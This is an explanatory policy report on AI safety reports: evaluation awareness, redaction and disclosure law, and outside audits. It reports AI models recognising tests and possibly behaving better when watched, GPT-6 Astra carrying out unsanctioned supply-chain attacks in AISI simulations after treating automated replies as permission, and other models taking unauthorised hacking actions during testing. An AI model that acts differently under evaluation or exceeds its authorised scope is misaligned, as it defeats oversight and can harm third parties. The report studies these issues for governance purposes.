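A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use or deliberately hide an ability. Researchers measure recognition most directly by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. They often score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from ordinary use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

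In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether nine frontier models could tell evaluations from real use. They gave the models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best model scored 0.83. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models with public weights seem to be worse at recognizing evaluations. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714.

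Developers' own tests may be much easier for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. It recognised tests built from real conversations far less often, labelling them as tests at no more than 2.6 times the rate for real conversations.

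A model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while taking it. Developers therefore also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some tests. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

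A model may mention being tested less often even as it gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, the older model identified 12.5% of tests and the newer one 45.5%, but the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A safety report that gave only the rate of unprompted mentions would suggest that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

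Donnelly and colleagues then examined whether researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had silently recognized a test. To label these silent conclusions, they trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any such thought out of its written reasoning. None of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign is an imperfect label, but the result gives developers reason for caution when they use such methods to estimate how often a model silently suspects a test.

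It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of dangerous tasks that needed a single reply and 6% of those in which the model kept controlling the robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

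Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested and found modest increases in some bad behaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, according to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic noted that wondering about a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, so the suppression may also have made the model worse at spotting it. Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between conditions, and another in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did.

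*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Developers can at least follow Li and colleagues' recommendation to publish a recognition score beside each safety result. They could also give separate failure rates for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test.

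### Bounded and open-ended use

A vehicle maker can limit its safety claim to an operational design domain (the conditions in which its cars will operate, such as particular streets and weather). It can then test the cars in those conditions, so the tests resemble actual use.

The limit works only if the car stays within it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers used to rely on a human operator to do this, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to refuse a trip outside its domain and respond safely if conditions suddenly change on the way. They describe a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A safety case that covered only open roads would not have helped if the car could not recognize that a road was closed.

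A general-purpose AI model has no comparable boundary. The same model may help with a tax return, a love letter and hospital software, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. The state laws require developers to list intended uses, but people can still use the model for other purposes. A developer can more easily limit who has access, which tools the model can use and how long it works without supervision.

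Tests before release can support a narrow safety claim better than a broad one. For example, a developer might claim only that a model is safe for writing software at 20 named companies, without internet access. Testers could sample that work fairly well. Buhl and colleagues suggest that more capable models may need such restricted safety cases. However, a developer that wants to sell to everyone has a strong commercial reason to make the broader claim.

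### Facts that make a report checkable

People can check a report after release only if it gives enough detail to repeat the measurement and makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. The examples below describe an imaginary test in which the developer found 12 failures.

| Fact | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version dated 3 March, with web search | The developer might release a different one |
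| Safeguards | Refusals on, outside filter off | Results with and without a filter describe different products |
| Number of trials | 100,000 replies, each from a different conversation chosen at random from February's use | The number limits what the test can show, and the selection determines which uses it covers |
| Scoring rule | A reply fails if it contains a usable step towards a banned task; the grader found 90 of 100 known failures | A later checker has to count the same things |
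| Predicted rate | 6 to 21 failures per 100,000 replies in the first month, using the same grader | An observed rate far outside the range would show that the prediction was wrong |

The predicted range covers only uncertainty from sampling. If the developer knows its test differs from real use, it should widen the range and explain why. The summaries that SB 53 requires need not include a prediction or the number of trials.

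Numerical predictions matter most for failures that stay uncommon. Before examining data from real use, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, but they could have claimed to be right if they had predicted only that the behaviour would be "rare".

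## What is published and what stays confidential

A developer that records its number of trials, its scoring rule and a predicted failure rate may have good reasons not to publish all of it, so lawmakers have to decide who should receive which facts. Publishing a safety report lets rivals look for weak tests and lets a hospital compare two models before buying one. The developer can include the exact test questions and the prompts that got past its filters if the report is confidential, but then only a few officials will be looking for mistakes.

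Publication may also change what companies do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may improve its safety practices to look "best in class" once competitors have disclosed theirs. A confidential filing creates much less of this pressure.

### Reasons to withhold

SB 53 lets developers remove material from a published report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. All four reasons can be legitimate, but readers lose much more information in some cases than in others.

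A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. A company's method for drawing out a model's full ability in a test could qualify. If the company withholds the method, rivals can't copy it, but researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. The company could help researchers judge this by publishing how many hours the testers spent and how much their work raised the score. A failure rate is harder to defend as a trade secret because knowing it doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

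Attack details are the easiest information to withhold without much loss to readers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and publishing one that still works would help attackers. Readers mainly need to know how many people tried to break the safeguards, how long the first success took, and whether the fix held. Without those facts, they can't tell whether a filter that underwent "extensive red-teaming" lasted ten minutes or a month.

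Publishing the biological test questions a model answered well could show a reader which steps towards a pathogen the model can help with. Later models might also train on the published answers, which would spoil the test. But if the questions are withheld, outside biologists cannot judge whether they cover the likely routes to a weapon. A summary doesn't give enough detail to judge this, so some independent experts need to see the questions in confidence.

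A developer might need to withhold details for national security if a government agency tested its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons with classified questions. The developer might never see the questions, but it could still report that the agency ran the test and whether the results led to any change in the model. Without that information, readers could not tell whether the test had taken place.

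### The redaction rules

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" on one of these grounds or to comply with another law. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

No official has to approve a redaction, and the developer doesn't have to send the state a full copy. The attorney general could seek the redacted text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect it mattered.

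The law also makes redaction largely unnecessary. A large developer only has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, so it can leave out an awkward detail instead of redacting it. It then has no redaction to describe or justify, and the five-year rule arguably doesn't cover the omitted detail. The ban on misleading statements still applies, but a short summary can omit a great deal without misleading anyone.

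The state doesn't get much more detail in confidence either, because the reports on internal use that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are also summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 expressly lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, so the office could end up being the only body that reads them. From 2027 the office must publish anonymized information about incidents every year, but it doesn't have to publish anything similar about internal use.

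The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's approach, which the Illinois law also follows in substance.

Under the EU's code of practice, signatories give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The AI Act obliges the office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office therefore receives more than any American state agency, but the European public has a weaker right to a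 report than Californians have. This difference may not matter much to readers in practice, because a developer that sells in both markets can publish one system card for both.

### The missing fields in vehicle crash data

Federal crash data for automated vehicles show what happens when companies can withhold a few important fields. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver-assistance systems. It publishes the individual records as well as totals, but its order let companies claim three fields as confidential business information:

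- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for
- the narrative, a written account of the crash

The narrative is the most serious loss because the public doesn't receive the vehicles' sensor data, and a reader usually has no other way to learn how the crash unfolded. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, criticized NHTSA for relying on drop-down menus and a text box for the narrative when the sensors can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour.

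Tesla routinely withheld crash narratives, including those for the robotaxis it launched in Austin in 2025, while Waymo published its own. A record without a narrative may still give the speed, direction of travel and damaged part of each vehicle. A reader might work out that another car hit a robotaxi from behind, but not whether the robotaxi had just braked hard for a plastic bag. In 2025, journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI used Waymo's narratives to examine its most serious crashes one by one, and concluded that other road users had caused most of them. Waymo's accounts are not neutral evidence, because the company wrote them, but publishing them allows others to check them against police reports and video.

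The other two fields help outsiders find patterns. Without the software version, they can't tell whether a type of crash stopped or started after an update. Without the design-domain field, they can't tell whether a system that crashed in fog drove badly in conditions it was designed for or failed to recognize conditions it was supposed to avoid, and these faults need different repairs.

*The Washington Post* sued for withheld data, and Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its system worked. That may well be true, but customers and safety researchers would want the data for the same purpose. A broad confidentiality rule can therefore hide facts precisely because they are informative about safety. By claiming confidentiality, Tesla kept the facts from outsiders but not from NHTSA, which still received the full reports.

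### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel people and companies to speak. A developer could therefore argue that a mandatory safety report is unconstitutional compelled speech.

The outcome would depend heavily on how strictly a court examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. Courts apply a more lenient test to some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own goods or services.

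In 2024, X Corp., the owner of the social network X, won an important challenge to a California disclosure law. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general, who was to publish the reports, on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that a company explaining what it counts as hate speech is expressing an opinion on a controversial subject rather than just describing a product, so it applied strict scrutiny. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce the provisions.

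Elon Musk's company xAI is now testing in court how far that reasoning extends to AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data on 12 topics, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

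District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued in generalities and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. This makes xAI's claim harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, since those companies may have revealed very little.

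The ruling was narrow. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which wasn't enough for an injunction. He thought there was still too little evidence to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

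### Facts, predictions and the recipient

A ruling on climate reports may matter more for AI safety reports than the xAI case. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment, one to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and one to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished the risk assessments from factual records of past emissions because the assessments call for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

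An AI transparency report contains facts about the company's own product, such as "The model completed four of 50 laboratory tasks." It also contains statements such as "The model poses no unacceptable risk of a biological attack," which combines a prediction with a judgement about what is acceptable, on a subject where people disagree sharply. A developer could use the climate ruling to challenge SB 53's required summaries of risk assessments while conceding that the state may demand test results.

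California would have some good replies. A transparency report concerns a particular product that the company is about to supply, so it is closer to a commercial transaction than a report on how climate change might affect a whole business is. SB 53 also requires the company only to summarize assessments it made under its own framework, using thresholds it chose. The court suggested voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative for climate risk, but California's legislature found that voluntary AI reporting had been inconsistent. A law that required companies to publish a safety case, meaning a full argument for why release is acceptable, would be more vulnerable to this challenge.

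A state can also strengthen its defense against a First Amendment challenge by requiring factual reports to a regulator instead of public statements. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit distinguished reporting to the government from disclosing directly to the public. Under that precedent, according to PPC Land, requirements to disclose directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A company that sends test results to a regulator doesn't have to deliver the state's message to its customers.

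The recipient alone doesn't settle the matter, since X Corp. won even though its reports went to the attorney general first. But those reports were also meant for publication and dealt with contested opinions, so a confidential filing of test results would be much easier to defend. It is less clear how a court would treat a confidential filing full of predictions, such as California's internal-use summaries.

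These precedents could change. The climate panel split 2–1, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett, in partial dissent, would have blocked even the direct emissions reports. He argued that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. A larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court could take up that disagreement. Ninth Circuit rulings also don't bind the federal courts that would hear challenges in New York or Illinois.

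### Different copies for different readers

Lawmakers can require different levels of detail for different readers. The table applies to safety reports a tiered design that Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted reviewers would get the details.

| Subject | Public summary | Regulator's full copy | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
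| Biological weapons test | Score, danger threshold, number of trials | Test questions and sample answers | The model itself, to try new questions |
| Jailbreaks | Number of testers, time to first success, whether the repair held | The successful prompts | The safeguards, to attack them again |
| Internal use | Types of task and general level of supervision | Share of changes that experts review | Activity records and interviews with staff |
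| Redactions | Type of material removed and the reason | The removed text | The records behind that text |

Companies have already tried parts of this, giving outsiders access for work they could not have done from a public summary. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions for a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage work. In another case that Charnock and colleagues cite, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards, then strengthened the safeguards using the jailbreaks the testers found.

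A regulator that holds full copies from every major developer would attract spies, because one break-in could expose the successful attacks on all their models. Officials could instead inspect the most dangerous material at the company's offices, as assessors can under UN Regulation No. 157 for vehicles. This protects the material better but makes it harder for officials to compare companies or return to a document after an incident.

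Someone also has to compare the public summary with the full report. If the summary mentions one successful jailbreak and the full report lists 40, only a person with both documents can notice the difference. The regulator would need the power to order a correction and to reject a redaction that only hides an embarrassing result.

Some information needs to stay confidential only for a time. A jailbreak prompt, for example, may be harmless once every model it worked on has been fixed or withdrawn. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to public ones, then publish this after a short delay. A law could set a date for reviewing each redaction. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted material for five years, but it doesn't require them to publish it once the reason for withholding it no longer applies.

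## Outside review and audit of safety reports

SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their reports for five years, but this helps only if someone checks that text against the evidence. How much a reviewer can find depends on access. Anyone can read a published framework, but repeating a test requires the model, an audit requires the company's records, and some facts will come out only if an employee reveals them.

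### Reading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frontier AI frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the passage behind it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. Companies can check and dispute each of the 780 judgements.

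Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The benchmark behind these low scores comes from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It came to 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying commitments that its competitors had already made.

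| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Governance practices should also be the easiest to copy, since a company can appoint an executive in charge of risk without doing new research. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

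Vague wording was the more serious problem for anyone checking a company's conduct. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so they could keep their commitments without taking those steps. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards together without any of them breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

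That is awkward for lawmakers who have built on these documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as breaking one.

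Their scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they admit that the scoring involved judgement. The scores predate January 2026, when SB 53 made frameworks compulsory for large developers. One of the researchers' complaints was that companies had weakened commitments without explaining why, and the law now requires these developers to publish a justification for each material change.

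Readers can also notice when a report is late or missing, which happened several times in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, called the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. These companies had at most broken voluntary promises. Since January 2026, a developer that deploys a new frontier model without a transparency report has broken California law. This applies even if the developer calls the release experimental, unless the primary purpose of giving people access is to develop or evaluate the model.

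However, OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 could still work for a company that trained a model with less computation than the threshold. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026. If another company released a model without a report, outsiders might not know whether it had broken the law or was below the threshold.

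### Repeating the tests

A reader who doubts a reported failure rate needs an outside evaluator to test the model. The evaluator should have the version the developer tested, and preferably the version it will release, because further training can change the result. The evaluator needs to run the model with its safeguards off, to learn what it attempts, and with them on, to learn what users will encounter. The evaluator also needs enough time to prompt the model well, and logs of its actions and written reasoning, since a pass or fail mark doesn't show why the model acted as it did.

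The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed in September 2026 how much such a test can add. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's test of OpenAI's model before its public release. A supply-chain attack reaches victims by tampering with software they rely on. AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. Other language models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, so it could not harm anyone. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt.

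Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the permitted targets to a list of local systems, so ambiguous instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

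In the logs, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. The percentages could not show this behaviour, and an evaluator who saw only the requests for permission might have given Astra credit for caution.

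OpenAI, by contrast, reported in its safety overview that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. It also reported in the system card that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Both organisations may have reported accurately. Most coding work gives a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose a situation resembling earlier incidents, in which models had gone beyond what they were allowed to do while trying to complete a test. A customer who wants help with ordinary code might reasonably rely on OpenAI's comparison, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Astra was safer than Sol in every setting.

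AISI considers the main limit of its figures to be that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have raised the rate, if Astra attacks more freely when it detects a simulation. AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside one. The 29.2% rate also doesn't describe the public product, whose classifiers should block such attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, measured whether models could break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. AISI again disabled the safeguards and warned that the results did not reflect public deployment. Running the same test with safeguards on and off would show how much they reduce the danger.

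The timing also limited the value of the September test. AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI could have used the results early, but customers had to wait until AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the developer doesn't have to publish their findings or wait for them to finish.

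Outside testing can do harm too. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which models had live internet access. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several they were not, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented a total of 19 actions by Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that a second outside tester disclosed incidents at the same time. AISI told GitHub, the software-hosting platform the models had reached, about the malicious activity and helped remove what the models had left behind. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

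OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop. That was sensible, but it also shows that the developer controls outsiders' access. A developer can tighten its conditions after an accident or an embarrassing finding, and outsiders may struggle to tell which prompted the change. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would therefore also need safety rules for their tests, so that a developer could insist on proper isolation but not use it as a pretext for restricting access.

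### Annual audits

Even a perfect outside test cannot show whether a developer followed its own framework. An auditor has to examine the company's records to learn who approved a release, which results they had seen, and whether staff applied the safeguards described in the report.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest, according to National Law Review. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version,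 and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

An Illinois audit can be only as strict as the framework it checks. If a framework says that a safety committee will approve every release after reading the results of the biological tests, the auditor can ask for the dated minutes and compare them with the release date. If it says only that "senior leaders consider relevant evidence as appropriate", the auditor will have trouble finding any breach. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, most frameworks in 2025 would have given an auditor little to test. Because the standard is "substantial" compliance, the auditor may also forgive small lapses, and will have to decide which lapses count as small.

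An annual auditor may spend much of the time on models that the company has already replaced. For example, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI had already published tests of GPT-6.2 by the start of December. This is less of a problem when auditors check procedures, which change more slowly than models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* makes the related point that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

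California has twice come close to requiring audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required them before release, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 provided for outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed, the San Francisco Public Press reports.

In September 2026 California instead regulated the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law to register with the state from January 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, though an audit may help reduce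 a company's legal liability if its AI causes harm. An executive order of 18 September moved some deadlines forward by about a year.

AB 1405 sets some useful rules for the audits that do take place. An auditor cannot review its own earlier work, and it must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The audit report must state the audit's scope, its results, and measures to correct any problems. But the law covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can help make a weapon might not be conducting such an audit, so the independence rules might not apply to it.

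The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the auditor's findings would not break any law.

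### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the developer for months and can follow a model from training to release. This would help with oversight of internal use, since an outsider who visits once a year may never see a model that the company uses only for its own research. An embedded evaluator could also notice staff rerunning a failed test until it passed, which would be hard to spot in a finished report.

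Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would require frontier laboratories to host outside evaluators, according to *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Newsom's September order also raised the possibility of placing California's approved verifiers on site.

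Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that access is enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw the day before a launch can tell the company's managers, but if they launch anyway, what the evaluator can do next depends on the contract. It would help if the contract gave evaluators the right to tell a regulator immediately and to publish their findings after the company has had time to fix anything an attacker could exploit. If a company pledges access without those rights, the findings might never reach anyone outside it.

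Bogen has also warned of capture, which happens when reviewers come to share the outlook of the company they review. People who spend months in the same office with the same engineers may start to accept their assumptions. In an extreme case, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. An evaluator who doesn't work for the developer would be more independent than those employees were. Rotating evaluators between companies would help further, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works, and developers would worry that evaluators might take what they learned to a competitor.

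### What officials can demand

Auditors and evaluators usually see only what a contract allows, but a regulator with legal powers can ask for more. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can request the documentation behind a Model Report and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or more direct access, including to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger and prompt an evaluation.

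These powers cover most of what an outside evaluator needs, and the developer cannot refuse an evaluator just because it dislikes them. But the office has to decide to use these powers, and since it doesn't approve models before release, it may well request access only after something has gone wrong.

NHTSA has had comparable powers over carmakers for decades. Section 30166 of the vehicle-safety law, which NHTSA could use to demand a safety case under H.R. 7390, also lets the agency inspect a manufacturer's premises and take testimony under oath. The agency used this section to order companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

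Officials can test a car more easily than an AI model. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and test the same car the public drives. An official who subscribes to a chatbot gets the public version with its safeguards on, and the company can quickly change that version. To test the model without its safeguards, or an earlier version that caused an accident, officials need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services that power.

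### When the developer pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, developers hire their own auditors. An auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing next year's contract, and other developers may be less willing to hire that auditor. There are so few large frontier developers that an auditor who upset two or three of them might have no clients left.

AB 1405 bars an audit if a financial, business or employment interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". Lawmakers presumably did not mean to include the auditor's ordinary fee, since that would rule out nearly all paid audits. The law also stops an auditor from assigning anyone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Moves from auditor to developer may be the greater risk, because an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to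 be lenient. The rule on employment interests would probably cover a firm job offer but not the hope of one.

This is a practical concern because the pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's November 2026 study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives developers' reports. The study discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its conclusions, but they show that a strict ban on past or future ties could leave a state with few qualified auditors.

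Even an unpaid evaluator has something to lose if it depends on a developer for access. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

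In November, the expert panel that Newsom convened proposed that California license auditors and have the power to revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or technical skill. It also proposed that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer choose their own. Assignment is the stronger remedy because it removes the developer's main means of rewarding leniency. It would work best if developers were also legally required to give the assigned auditor full access, since they could otherwise punish a strict auditor by answering slowly.

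The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. While audits remain optional, this could lead companies to buy fewer of them by making them more expensive.

Governments can also check the work of outside testers, as the EU does for vehicles. Carmakers in the EU generally choose and pay the technical services that test their vehicles. After Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, the EU kept this arrangement but gave the European Commission powers to retest cars already on the market and to review the work of national approval authorities. A state could similarly have its own experts repeat a few AI audits each year, without telling auditors in advance which ones, so that auditors have a reason to be careful with all of them.

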